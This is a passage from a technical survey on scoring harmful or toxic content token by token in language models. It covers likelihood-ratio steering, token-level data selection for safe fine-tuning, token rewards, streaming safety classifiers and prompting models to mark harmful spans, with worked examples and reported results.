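$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left( \frac{P^{+}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^{-}(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

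where $P$ is the model being steered, $P^{+}$ the expert and $P^{-}$ the anti-expert. The log of the fraction is $-s_t$, the token score with its sign reversed. With the setting of $\alpha = 2$ in the main experiments, a token 20 times as probable under the anti-expert has its probability divided by 400 before rescaling. DExperts uses only the current token's ratio, while GeDi's probability also includes the evidence from earlier tokens.

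GPT-2 generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. For 52.0% of the prompts, Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, judged at least one continuation toxic. The rate fell to 21.7% with GeDi and 12.8% with the largest version of DExperts. GeDi and DExperts were trained on different data, so DExperts' use of separate models may not explain the whole gap. DExperts roughly matched GeDi when trained on about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of clean text.

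The expert and the anti-expert were trained on comments from the same source, so the ratio cancels what the two sets have in common. When Liu and colleagues used the unmodified GPT-2 as the expert, the toxicity rate rose to 19.1% and the text became less fluent. Krause and colleagues make a similar point about a model trained on positive and negative movie reviews. Both control codes make "cinematic" likely, so the word cancels out, and the model could steer the tone of book passages without turning them into reviews.

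FUDGE needs no model of toxic or clean text. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a classifier on prefixes, meaning the first word of a text, the first two words and so on, each with the label of the finished text. The classifier learns to predict whether the text will eventually have some property. Applying Bayes' rule to two successive prefixes gives a token score:

$$s_t = \log \frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid x_{\le t})}{P(\text{clean} \mid x_{\le t})} - \log \frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid x_{<t})}{P(\text{clean} \mid x_{<t})}.$$

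If the classifier's probability of toxicity rises from 0.50 to 0.95 after the token "idiot", that token scores 2.9. A perfect prefix classifier would give the same scores as a perfect pair of language models. In practice the two approaches make different errors, because the classifier must judge unfinished texts while the language models must estimate the probabilities of individual words. The toxicity reward from Wu and colleagues is also a difference between successive classifier scores, but it is calculated sentence by sentence.

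Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topic control and formality in translation, not on toxicity. In the poetry task, a model had to complete a couplet with the right meter, rhyme and sentence ending. GPT-2 never succeeded, a version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic checker only 45% of the time, so FUDGE's similar score reflects the checker's limits more than FUDGE's skill at poetry.

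### Evidence about a text is not a loss weight

A log-likelihood ratio measures how much a token adds to the evidence that a text is toxic, not what a model would learn from training on it. Take these invented probabilities for "You son of a bitch":

| Token | Toxic code | Clean code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| son | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 3.00 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
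| a | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| bitch | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The scores add up to about 4.2, which with an even prior correctly gives a 0.98 probability of toxicity. But most of that total comes from "son". The swear word is almost certain under both codes by that point in the phrase, so it scores less than the function words. A mask with a threshold of 1 would remove "son" from the training targets but still train the model to finish the phrase.

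The same thing can happen inside a word. If the tokenizer splits a rare slur into three pieces, the first may score high and the other two near zero, because only one word begins with that first piece. Giving every piece the word's total score would fix this case. Phrases are harder because the developer first has to know where they start and end.

Evidence of an attribute can also appear before the attribute itself. In one of Yang and Klein's examples, FUDGE steers a text toward the topic of space by writing about a "mysterious ship". "Ship" isn't on the list of space words, but it leads easily to "Earth", which is. This helps when generating text, but in a loss mask it would flag harmless words that often come before insults, such as "people like you". An early flag is sometimes right, though. Liu and colleagues illustrate DExperts with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed",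 where the toxic model gives "her" more weight than "his". Here "her" starts a description of an assault, which a word list would miss.

Matching the sources of the two corpora cancels only the features they share. If toxic comments are more often about politics, politicians' names will score above zero, much as Rusert's classifier learned to flag "trump". Dialect could cause the same problem if annotators wrongly mark many comments in some dialect as toxic, because the dialect's ordinary words then become more probable under the toxic code. Ten such words with a score of 0.5 each would add up to 5, enough to raise a polite comment's probability of toxicity from a prior of 0.5 to 0.99. A loss mask with a threshold of 1 would leave all ten words unmasked, but continuous weights would reduce the training on each of them.

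Rare tokens have unreliable ratios. Suppose a name occurs three times in a million tokens of toxic text and once in a million tokens of clean text. Simple counting gives a score of 1.10, but one more occurrence in the clean text would lower it to 0.41. Language models do better than counting because they generalize across contexts, but they still have few examples of rare tokens to learn from. Adding 0.001 to both probabilities would stabilize the scores. A token with probabilities of 0.00002 and 0.000001 would then fall from 3.0 to 0.02, while "idiot", with 0.02 and 0.001, would fall only to 2.35. However, this would also push the scores of rare slurs toward zero. DExperts avoids the problem during generation by considering only tokens to which the main model assigns a fairly high probability, but a program that scores existing text has to score every token in it.

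### TOSS and fine-tuning data

Newer methods apply the same ratio to other pairs of models, such as an aligned model and an uncensored one, or a model before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). In the DPO case, the ratio acts as an implicit reward for each token. TOSS is the closest to this report's subject because it uses the ratio to decide which tokens to train on. It is meant to let customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data while the model continues to refuse dangerous requests.

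Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, first make two copies of the chat model. They fine-tune one on harmful requests with harmful answers and the other on ordinary, useful answers. Each token of the customer's data then gets the score

$$s = \log p_{\text{harmful}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{useful}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The program ranks all response tokens in the dataset together and masks the 10% with the highest scores. This avoids choosing a score threshold, but it masks a tenth of the response tokens no matter how harmless the data is.

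The main test used 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all of these examples, so a 50% win rate is a tie. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests, SlimOrca is a set of ordinary tasks, and SEAL is an earlier method that discards whole examples.

| Method | Win rate, HEx-PHI | Win rate, SlimOrca | Harmful requests not refused, HEx-PHI | Harmfulness of answers (1–5), HEx-PHI |
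|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.0% | 50.0% | 87.0% | 4.18 |
| Masking random tokens | 65.0% | 48.0% | 82.7% | 3.52 |
| SEAL | 68.8% | 57.4% | 73.9% | 3.02 |
| TOSS | 87.5% | 68.4% | 54.5% | 2.72 |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.8% | 68.9% | 43.6% | 2.09 |

TOSS did much better than discarding whole examples. Li and colleagues also tried averaging the token scores over each example and discarding the highest-scoring examples. This did substantially worse than masking tokens, which is good evidence that the finer scores helped. But the TOSS model still failed to refuse more than half of the harmful requests. That figure may be somewhat too high, because a program detected refusals by keywords. When a user wanted to lace food with drugs, the TOSS model answered "Oh no, little one!" and suggested playing games instead. A keyword list could easily miss that refusal.

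Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model's predictions with those of the original and harmful models. They found the largest shifts toward the harmful model in the first few tokens of an answer, where agreeing to help replaces a refusal. Such an opening can be polite, so a detector of toxic spans is unlikely to flag it. Masking the first five tokens of every answer made the model safer but worse at ordinary tasks.

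TOSS depends heavily on its harmful model. In tests on Llama-2-7B, training that model on 1,300 harmful examples gave a win rate of about 70% on HEx-PHI. The win rate fell to 56% with 1,000 examples and to 44% with 500, which was worse than no masking. TOSS-Pro improves the harmful model by also training it on the customer's examples with the highest-scoring tokens. After two rounds, the win rate reached about 74% for all three starting set sizes.

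Li and colleagues didn't compare the masked tokens with spans marked by people. In their examples, the mask covers both harmful phrases and apparently harmless words. They take this as a sign that harmless-looking tokens can weaken a model's safety, but some of these words could have been masked in error. The datasets used to train the harmful and useful models also differed in style, so the score may partly measure style or quality. In a test on data without explicitly harmful content, TOSS won 60.6% of comparisons on ordinary tasks but only 55.8% on HEx-PHI, about the same as SEAL's 55.6%. This pattern would make sense if many of the masked tokens were poor writing rather than unsafe content.

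### LLaDA-Guard and masked text

LLaDA-Guard calculates the likelihood ratio with a different kind of language model. Instead of predicting tokens from left to right, a masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, fine-tuned one with eight billion parameters on 40,000 labeled prompts and conversations. To check a prompt or response, the program hides some of its tokens and compares how well the model restores them under the labels "unsafe" and "safe":

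$$s(M) = \log p(x_M \mid x_{\bar{M}}, \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x_M \mid x_{\bar{M}}, \text{safe}).$$

Here $M$ is the part under review and $x_{\bar{M}}$ is the rest of the conversation. A positive score means the text is more probable under the "unsafe" label. The model can't calculate these probabilities exactly, so the program hides a random 15% of the tokens, repeats this three times for each label, and scales up the results.

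LLaDA-Guard's average F1 on six datasets was 84.9, compared with 84.8 for WildGuard and 82.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard. Its average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 8.8 percentage points, lower than WildGuard's 10.9 and Qwen3Guard's 13.8. It also accepted 87.9% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, while WildGuard accepted 77.0% and Qwen3Guard 80.2%. Using the same LLaDA-Guard weights to predict the verdict directly, instead of reconstructing the text, gave an average F1 about four points lower. That comparison may favor reconstruction, because the training losses scored the text and not the verdict.

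These scores are all for whole prompts and responses. To score tokens, Lek and colleagues return to erasure, hiding one token at a time and measuring how far $s(M)$ falls. This takes many more runs, and it could again give low scores to insults that appear together.

Lek and colleagues tested the token scores by rewriting unsafe prompts. The program hid the highest-scoring tokens, LLaDA-Guard filled the gaps under the label "safe", and Qwen3Guard judged the result. With the largest editing budget, 60.7% of prompts became safe on average, compared with 53.0% when the program chose tokens by LLaDA-Guard's attention weights and 52.1% when it used WildGuard's. The rate varied widely between datasets, from 99% on XSTest to 17% on OpenAI's moderation data.

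The test doesn't show that the chosen tokens are the ones people would mark, and neither Lek and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared their results with human spans. One successful rewrite changed "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" to "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". The new prompt is safe, but the edit replaced "end" and "world" as well as "cause", and a rewrite that changes the subject still gets full credit on the test.

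## Token-level reward models and streaming safety classifiers

Chatbot developers collect preference data, in which a person or a language model sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model trained on these choices gives each response a single score. If a response describes the Danube correctly but loses because it insults the user, the data record the loss but not which words caused it.

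Developers of streaming safety classifiers have a similar problem. These classifiers check a response while a chatbot is still writing it, so they must give a verdict at every token, but most safety datasets label only complete responses. Both groups have found ways to turn labels for whole responses into scores for tokens.

### Splitting the reward for a response

A preference model usually gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $R(x, y)$. The probability that the chosen response $y^c$ beats the rejected response $y^r$ is then $\sigma(R(x, y^c) - R(x, y^r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + \exp(-z))$. The most direct way to get token rewards is to define $R$ as their sum and train on the same choices:

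$$R(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x, y_{\le t}), \qquad L = -\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y^c) - R(x, y^r)\bigr).$$

This loss depends only on each response's total score. Suppose "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" has a total of 0 and the version that starts with "You stupid idiot" has a total of $-3$. The model gives a 0.95 probability that the clean version is preferred, whether the $-3$ is on "idiot" or on "Sea". Only other examples can favor putting the penalty on "idiot". If the word occurs in many rejected responses that end differently, penalizing it is the simplest way to fit them all. But a harmless word that often occurs in rejected responses would get a penalty for the same reason.

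A developer who already has a reward model can divide its score by attention. Such a model often reads its score off the last token, whose attention weights $\alpha_t$ can be rescaled to sum to 1 over the response:

$$r_t = \alpha_t R(x, y).$$

This method gives every token a reward with the same sign as the whole response's score, so it can't single out a bad word in a good response. If a response scores $-2$ and "idiot" gets 40% of the attention, the reward for "idiot" is $-0.8$. If the insult gets the same share of attention in an otherwise excellent response that scores $+2$, its reward is $+0.8$.

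Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chat model on preferences without a separate reward model. It compares the probability $p$ that the model in training gives to a response with the probability $q$ from a frozen reference model. The log of their ratio serves as the reward, and it splits exactly into token rewards:

$$r_t = \gamma \bigl( \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \bigr).$$

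With the constant $\gamma$ set to 0.1, a token whose probability falls from 0.02 to 0.002 during training has a reward of $-0.23$. As with GeDi's likelihood ratio, most of the penalty for an offensive phrase can fall on its first word. DPO also trains on each response's total reward, so its loss does not require the reward to be on the right token.

The fourth approach attributes a reward model's output to individual tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, call their version P2T, for "process to token". It starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning. The influence of token $i$ is the change in the score when a padding token takes its place:

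$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} R(E)^{\top} (\mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{e}_\varnothing).$$

Here $E$ contains the vectors of all tokens, $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the vector of token $i$, and $\mathbf{e}_\varnothing$ is the padding token's vector. The exact difference is a form of erasure and needs a separate forward pass for each token. The gradient approximation needs only one forward and one backward pass, but it can miss an important token if the score has leveled off, as in the example with two insults.

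P2T then gives each token the reward $R_s$ for its whole step plus a share based on its influence:

$$r_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|}.$$

The formula ignores the sign of the influence, which would be a serious flaw in a harm score. Suppose a step has a reward of 0.6 and three tokens with influences of $-0.3$, $0.1$ and $0.2$. With the default $\eta = 0.5$, the tokens' rewards are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.70, so the token that lowered the score gets the highest reward. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the sign, but it performed worse. They suggest that the positive and negative terms may have been out of balance. A developer who wants harm scores could use $-I_i$ directly.

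The token rewards are also nearly uniform within long steps. If a step of 100 tokens has a reward of $-1$, a token with an average share of the influence gets $-1.005$, and one with 20% of the influence gets $-1.1$. Wu and colleagues keep the step reward as a baseline because the attributions are noisy.

The P2T experiments tested reasoning, not harm. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% after ordinary GRPO training and 53.8% with P2T. The ordinary run rewarded only the final answer, whereas P2T added rewards for each step and divided them among tokens, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the division.

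### Selective and dense labels in Text2Grad

*Text2Grad* gets its token rewards from written criticism instead of preferences. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique, and quotes good and poor spans that the critique supports. Tokens in good spans get a reward of $+1$, tokens in poor spans get $-1$, and the rest get 0. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to produce the same kind of critique and spans. Its labels are then used as rewards to train another model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

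In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L measure how closely a summary matches one written by a person. ROUGE-1 is based on the words the two summaries share, and ROUGE-L on the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.

| Training | Tokens with a label | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 0.285 | 0.195 |
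| Dense token labels | about 70% | 0.222 | 0.196 |
| PPO with one score per summary | none | 0.365 | 0.262 |
| Text2Grad's selected spans | about 30% | 0.400 | 0.291 |

Labeling 70% of the tokens gave worse results than a single score for the whole summary, and a lower ROUGE-1 than no reinforcement learning. The dense labels fell mostly on function words, while the selected spans had to match a point in the critique. Because the two versions differed in which tokens they labeled as well as how many, the result doesn't prove that fewer labels are better. Labeling a random 30% of the tokens would help separate the two effects. *Text2Grad* overstates its advantage over PPO in the text, which gives 6.7 ROUGE-L points when the table shows 2.9.

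Having GPT-4o reason before it chooses the spans seems to matter. When it chose them without reasoning, ROUGE-L was 0.275. On programming tasks, leaving out the reasoning lowered the average success rate from 66.1% to 59.2%, below PPO's 62.5%.

The Llama model's labels were only moderately accurate, even judged against GPT-4o's. On the summaries, GPT-4o agreed with 58% of the tokens the Llama model labeled as poor, and the Llama model found 43% of the tokens GPT-4o labeled as poor. On open-ended questions, these figures were 46% and 22%. The trained model still did slightly better than PPO on all three benchmarks, so token rewards can apparently help even when many of them are wrong.

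*Text2Grad* argues that precision matters more than recall, because a reward with the wrong sign pushes the model in the wrong direction, while a missed token gets no reward of its own. This argument doesn't apply to a loss mask, because a missed harmful token has a weight of 1 and the model learns it like any other token.

Reinforcement learning also spreads the effect of a well-placed label to earlier tokens. With PPO and a typical discount of 0.95 per token, a reward of $-1$ on "idiot" lowers the advantage of the token ten positions earlier by 0.60, whereas a loss weight on "idiot" applies only to that word.

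### How Qwen3Guard labels tokens

Streaming classifiers need a label for each token in their training data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes a way to produce these from responses already labeled "unsafe" or "controversial". The method looks for the first token at which the response becomes unsafe.

For each token, several language models continue the response from that point. A separate version of Qwen3Guard, which reads complete texts, then judges every finished response. If $P_i$ is the response up to token $i$ and $R_{i,1}, \dots, R_{i,k}$ are its continuations, the token becomes a candidate when

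$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\bigl[P_i \text{ followed by } R_{i,j} \text{ is unsafe or controversial}\bigr] \ge 0.85.$$

The Qwen Team chose 85% because it matched human judgments well in pilot experiments.

This test alone would often place the start too early. Suppose a user asks for an insulting message to a colleague and the response begins "Sure, here is a message". Most continuations will contain an insult, but the response doesn't contain one yet. A large language model therefore also judges each candidate token using only the text so far. The first token that passes both tests is the onset, and all tokens from there on get the response's original label. If the message continues "you are a worthless idiot", the onset would probably be "worthless".

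The procedure takes a lot of compute, since a 300-token response needs 3,000 continuations at ten per token, but developers only need to run it on the training data. The finished classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, reads each token once and immediately outputs probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". In the tests, it flagged a response only after judging two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial, to prevent false alarms from a single token.

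The Qwen Team had annotators mark the first sentence in which a response became unsafe or controversial, rather than the exact token, because people agree poorly on token labels. The team removed responses with inconsistent annotations, which left 813. In nearly 86% of these, the classifier's first flag fell in the marked sentence. The figure would presumably be lower with the disputed responses included, and a flag in the right sentence can still be many tokens away from the right word.

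Streaming reduced accuracy on whole responses only slightly. The four-billion-parameter streaming version had an average F1 of 81.8 on English benchmarks, compared with 83.7 for the version that reads the complete response.

### HaloGuard 2.0 and the influence of the prompt

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a smaller streaming classifier from the authors' company, Astroware AI. The developers also used onset labels but obtained them differently. For most of the training data, a language model quoted the first span that made a response unsafe, and a program found the quote in the text. If two language models disagreed about a response, the developers did not train on it. For later training data, they generated the safe beginning and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful part began.

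The program stores the onset as a character position and gives the "unsafe" label to the first token that ends after that position. A token that straddles the onset is therefore labeled unsafe, as it would be under spaCy's "expand" setting.

Training gives extra weight to tokens within 16 positions of the onset, if the response starts out safe. With $y_t$ as the label, $p_t$ as the classifier's prediction and $\text{CE}$ as the usual classification loss, the total is

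$$L = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, \text{CE}(y_t, p_t)}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if } t \text{ is within 16 tokens of the onset} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the first phase of training, $\lambda$ was 5, so if a 200-token response becomes unsafe halfway through, the 33 tokens around the onset carry about half of the total weight. These weights help the classifier learn when to stop a response and aren't harm scores for training a language model.

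The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 had learned to classify the prompt instead of the response. About 98% of the unsafe responses in its training data were unsafe from the first token, so it could usually predict the label from the prompt alone. Lenin and colleagues tested this with 332 pairs of responses. Each pair answered the same prompt, but only one response became harmful. The classifier flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It typically flagged harmful responses 40 tokens before they became harmful.

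A loss mask built from such scores could remove refusals and other safe answers to dangerous-sounding questions, which are often the answers a developer most wants a model to learn. High accuracy on whole responses doesn't rule out this problem if most dangerous-sounding prompts in the test set have harmful responses.

The developers then trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 new responses. Each safe response had a harmful counterpart to the same prompt, and about half of the harmful ones started out safe. Averaging the weights of the old and new classifiers raised the average F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6. The developers had chosen the flagging thresholds on the same benchmarks, but choosing them on one half and testing on the other still gave 83.3. They had also used errors on these benchmarks to decide what the new training data should contain, an advantage that this check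 doesn't remove.

Averaging the two classifiers undid some of the improvement in detecting onsets. In an earlier round of experiments, the newly trained classifier detected 72.6% of onsets, while the average detected 47.6%. The average had the better F1 on whole responses (81.0 against 76.3), and the developers released an averaged model. The newly trained classifier might have been the better choice for per-token scores, despite its lower F1.

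HaloGuard's policy also limits its use as a source of toxicity scores. The policy counts a rude response as safe if it gives no harmful help, so a classifier that followed it perfectly would give "You stupid idiot" a low score. Qwen3Guard's policy does cover insults and hate speech.

### Labeling strategies for the Streaming Content Monitor

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, took a different approach for their classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor. They labeled individual words as harmful, so the labels can return to "harmless" after a harmful passage. They refer to four strategies for finding these words but describe and report results for only three:

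- **Likelihood difference.** An aligned model and an uncensored version of it read the same harmful response. A token counts as harmful if its likelihood differs by at least 0.5 between them.
- **Deletion.** GPT-4o-mini makes a response harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and the deleted words count as harmful.
- **Parts of speech.** A language model labels each sentence as harmful or harmless. In harmful sentences, content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives count as harmful, and function words don't.

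The likelihood difference is related to GeDi's ratio, but it is always small when both models give a token a low probability. A rare slur with a probability of 0.02 under one model and 0.001 under the other has a ratio of 20 but a difference of only 0.019. With a threshold of 0.5, the method can flag only tokens to which at least one model assigns a high probability.

Some of the worked examples in the deletion prompt could teach GPT-4o-mini to delete words that aren't harmful. One removes "regardless of" from a harmless sentence about treating people with respect whatever their beliefs, and another removes "request" from a polite refusal. A third correctly removes "Igniting fires" from a sentence about vehicles.

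Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the monitor with each set of labels:

| Labeling strategy | Precision, harmful responses | Recall, harmful responses | F1, harmful responses | F1, harmless responses | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood difference | 81.81 | 99.22 | 89.68 | 90.15 | 89.92 |
| Deletion | 92.77 | 90.96 | 91.85 | 93.68 | 92.76 |
| Parts of speech | 97.37 | 97.97 | 97.67 | 98.15 | 97.91 |

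The scores measure whether the monitor classified whole responses correctly, not whether the token labels were right. The monitor flags a response once it has found a set number of harmful tokens, so it could score well even if the labels marked many harmless words in every harmful response as harmful. Li and colleagues also inspected the labels by hand and found neither of the first two strategies reliable enough.

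They chose the part-of-speech rule and used it to build FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses. They acknowledge that the rule may miss nuances that depend on meaning and context, and that the monitor may make errors on kinds of harm the data don't cover. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46.0% of sentences and 32.8% of words are labeled harmful. If harmful sentences are about as long as others, the rule marks roughly 70% of the words in them, which is much like labeling whole sentences and skipping words such as "the" and "of".

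The finished monitor is also trained to predict harm before it appears, by linking the token scores to the label of the full response. On average, it stops harmful responses after 18% of their tokens. Li and colleagues found that conjunctions were common just before it stopped a response. For example, a response might give a warning, then say "However" and give instructions for a crime. Recognizing such cues helps the monitor stop a response early, but a loss mask built from its scores might remove harmless transition words.

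Li and colleagues also used the monitor's scores $s_t$ to train a language model. Their version of DPO multiplies each token reward in the rejected response by its harm score:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\sum_t r_t^{c} - \sum_t s_t\, r_t^{r}\Bigr).$$

Here $r_t^c$ and $r_t^r$ are the DPO token rewards for the chosen and rejected responses. Training lowers the probabilities of harmful tokens in the rejected response and has little direct effect on the others.

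The results were mixed. GPT-4.1 rated the harmlessness of each model's responses from 1 to 10, with higher scores for safer ones:

| Type of prompt | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional harm | 2.3 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| Insults | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Crime | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Physical harm | 3.9 | 5.7 | 3.9 |

Token scores helped greatly with emotional harm but removed the gain ordinary DPO had made on physical harm. Helpfulness fell slightly, from 5.61 to 5.42. Many of the harmlessness averages are exact tenths, which suggests these categories had only about ten prompts. The two DPO runs also used different values of $\gamma$ (0.1 and 0.05), so the token scores may not explain the whole difference. Li and colleagues describe this experiment as preliminary.

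### Onset labels and local labels

One response in FineHarm shows why a good label for stopping a chatbot can be a poor one for training. The user asks for a sorted list of numbers, a poem about the ocean, instructions for breaking into someone's email, and a quick breakfast recipe, and the response provides all four. The table compares the onset and local labels for each passage and includes invented scores that a streaming classifier might give.

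| Passage | Onset label | Local label | Score at the end of the passage | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted numbers | safe | safe | 0.01 | |
| Poem | safe | safe | 0.01 | 0 |
| First harmful instruction | unsafe | unsafe | 0.95 | 7.5 |
| Remaining instructions | unsafe | unsafe | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| Omelet recipe | unsafe | safe | 0.98 | 0 |

A streaming classifier should stop the response at the first harmful instruction. If it does, the user never sees the later text, so the labels on that text don't affect the user. Labeling everything after the first harmful token as unsafe can help, because a classifier that misses that token gets more chances to stop the response.

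In a loss mask, the same labels would remove the recipe from the training targets, but they could also discard a lot of harmless text. In FineHarm, harmful responses to harmful prompts average 21 sentences, of which about 10 are harmful. If the harmful sentences were scattered at random, the first would usually come within the first few sentences, and an onset mask would cover about 20 of the 21, about half of them harmless. Real harmful sentences tend to come in groups, so the mask could discard less harmless text than this.

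One advantage of onset labels for training is that an onset mask would cover a step such as "Wait for a reply", which looks harmless by itself but may be an essential part of harmful instructions. A word-by-word detector might miss it.

A prefix-based score rates the whole text so far. A developer who has only this kind of score can try to get a score for each token by subtracting the previous score from the current one, as FUDGE does. This works exactly when the score is a running total of evidence from individual tokens, like GeDi's log-odds without the division by length.

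Subtraction works less well with a classifier trained on onset labels. Its target stays at "unsafe" after the first harmful token, so its score has little room to rise after that. In the table, the recipe correctly has a change of 0, but the changes across all tokens in the remaining instructions total only 0.9. A mask based on these changes would catch the beginning of the instructions and leave most of the rest in the training targets. The share of unsafe continuations that Qwen3Guard uses has the same problem, because every continuation of a harmful response still contains the harmful part.

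A better option is to remove the earlier harmful passages before scoring a new one. The classifier's input would then contain the user's request and the recipe but not the email instructions, so the recipe should get a low score. But this works only if the classifier bases its score on the response. The user's request is still for help breaking into someone's email, so a classifier like the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 might flag the recipe anyway.

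## Prompted language models as span annotators

A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model to identify the harmful words in a text. This requires no marked spans, and the developer can change the definition of harm by rewriting the prompt. *ToxiTrace*, *Text2Grad* and *HaloGuard 2.0* all describe training data whose spans came from prompted models. But a prompted model outputs text rather than a label for each token, so a program has to convert the output into positions in the source.

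### Ways to ask for a span

Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, sort existing prompts into three formats. For the Danube comment, the correct answers would look like this:

| Format | Answer | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | `<toxic>You stupid idiot</toxic>, the Danube flows into the Black Sea` | The model alters the text as it copies |
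| Indexing | Characters 0 to 15 | The model miscounts |
| Matching | "You stupid idiot" | The model alters the quote, or the quote occurs more than once |

Language models have difficulty giving character positions because they process tokens and have no direct access to those positions. If the model answers "4 to 19" here instead of the positions of "stupid idiot", the program flags "stupid idiot, th". Writing the position before each word helps, but it clutters the text and may make it harder for the model to interpret.

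Tagging and matching depend on exact copying, and models tend to correct typos and capitalization as they copy. If a comment contains "your an idoit" and the model quotes "you're an idiot", the program won't find the quote in the source. Abusive comments could be especially prone to this problem, since many contain misspellings and disguised swear words. A difference in spacing can also prevent a match. In one example from Semin and colleagues, the source has "Saint - Gaudens" and Llama 3.3 70B quotes "Saint-Gaudens".

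A correct quote is still ambiguous if the quoted text appears more than once. Suppose the comment is "The idiot in Dostoevsky's novel is kinder than you, idiot" and the model quotes "idiot". A program that takes the first match flags the reference to the character and leaves the insult in the training targets. The prompt can also ask for the occurrence number, but that again requires the model to count.

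Tagging avoids the ambiguity because the tags sit next to the right word, but the model has to write out the whole text. In Semin and colleagues' formats, the answer for a 10,000-character article with two six-letter insults is about 10,056 characters long with tagging, 83 with matching and 34 with indexing.

Constrained decoding prevents altered quotes by limiting which tokens the model can output. In LogitMatch, the version Semin and colleagues introduce, a quote has to begin with a token from the source, and the model can then only continue with the next source token or close the quote. If the source says "stupid idiot" and the quote starts with "stupid", the model can add "idiot" or stop. This guarantees that the quote exists in the text, but not that it is toxic or that the program will find the right occurrence. The method also needs the model's raw scores for possible next tokens,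 which some commercial models, such as GPT-5-mini, don't expose.

### Comparing the formats

Semin and colleagues tested the formats on four tasks, none of which involves toxicity. The models had to find names of people, organizations and places in 13 languages, grammatical errors by learners of English, and errors in translations from English into nine languages. In the fourth task, which was synthetic, they had to find words that match a pattern, but only where certain other words come before or after them, so the same words often occurred several times.

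The results below are character F1 scores for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, averaged over five runs. A character counts as correct only if its category is also right.

| Format | Names | Grammar errors | Translation errors | Pattern lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 73.3 | 27.2 | 10.2 | 40.2 |
| Indexing | 19.1 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 34.1 |
| Indexing, with positions written in the text | 33.7 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 45.4 |
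| Matching | 74.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 42.8 |
| Matching, with occurrence number | 73.0 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 70.1 |
| LogitMatch | 73.3 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 40.1 |
| LogitMatch, with occurrence number | 72.4 | 21.3 | 11.8 | 68.6 |

Plain indexing did worst on every task. Occurrence numbers helped a lot when words were repeated but made little difference for names and translation errors. LogitMatch did better than ordinary matching for grammar errors, where the source text often has unusual spacing.

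Semin and colleagues consider tagging the most consistent format, but its lead on grammar errors may not carry over to toxicity. Some grammar errors are missing words, which have no text to quote, so the matching prompts asked for the preceding word instead. Toxic spans always contain text, so they don't need this workaround.

Reasoning mode raised Qwen3-8B's tagging score from 73.3 to 84.3 on names and from 40.2 to 89.4 on pattern lookup, but the score on translation errors fell slightly, from 10.2 to 9.8. Reasoning thus seems to help a model find and report positions more than it helps with difficult judgments. Gemma 4 31B, which had the highest scores on most tasks, reached only 14.2 on translation errors with tagging, or 32.5 when scoring ignored the error category. Detecting toxicity also requires judgment, so a better output format would probably solve only part of the problem.

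### Models compared with human annotators

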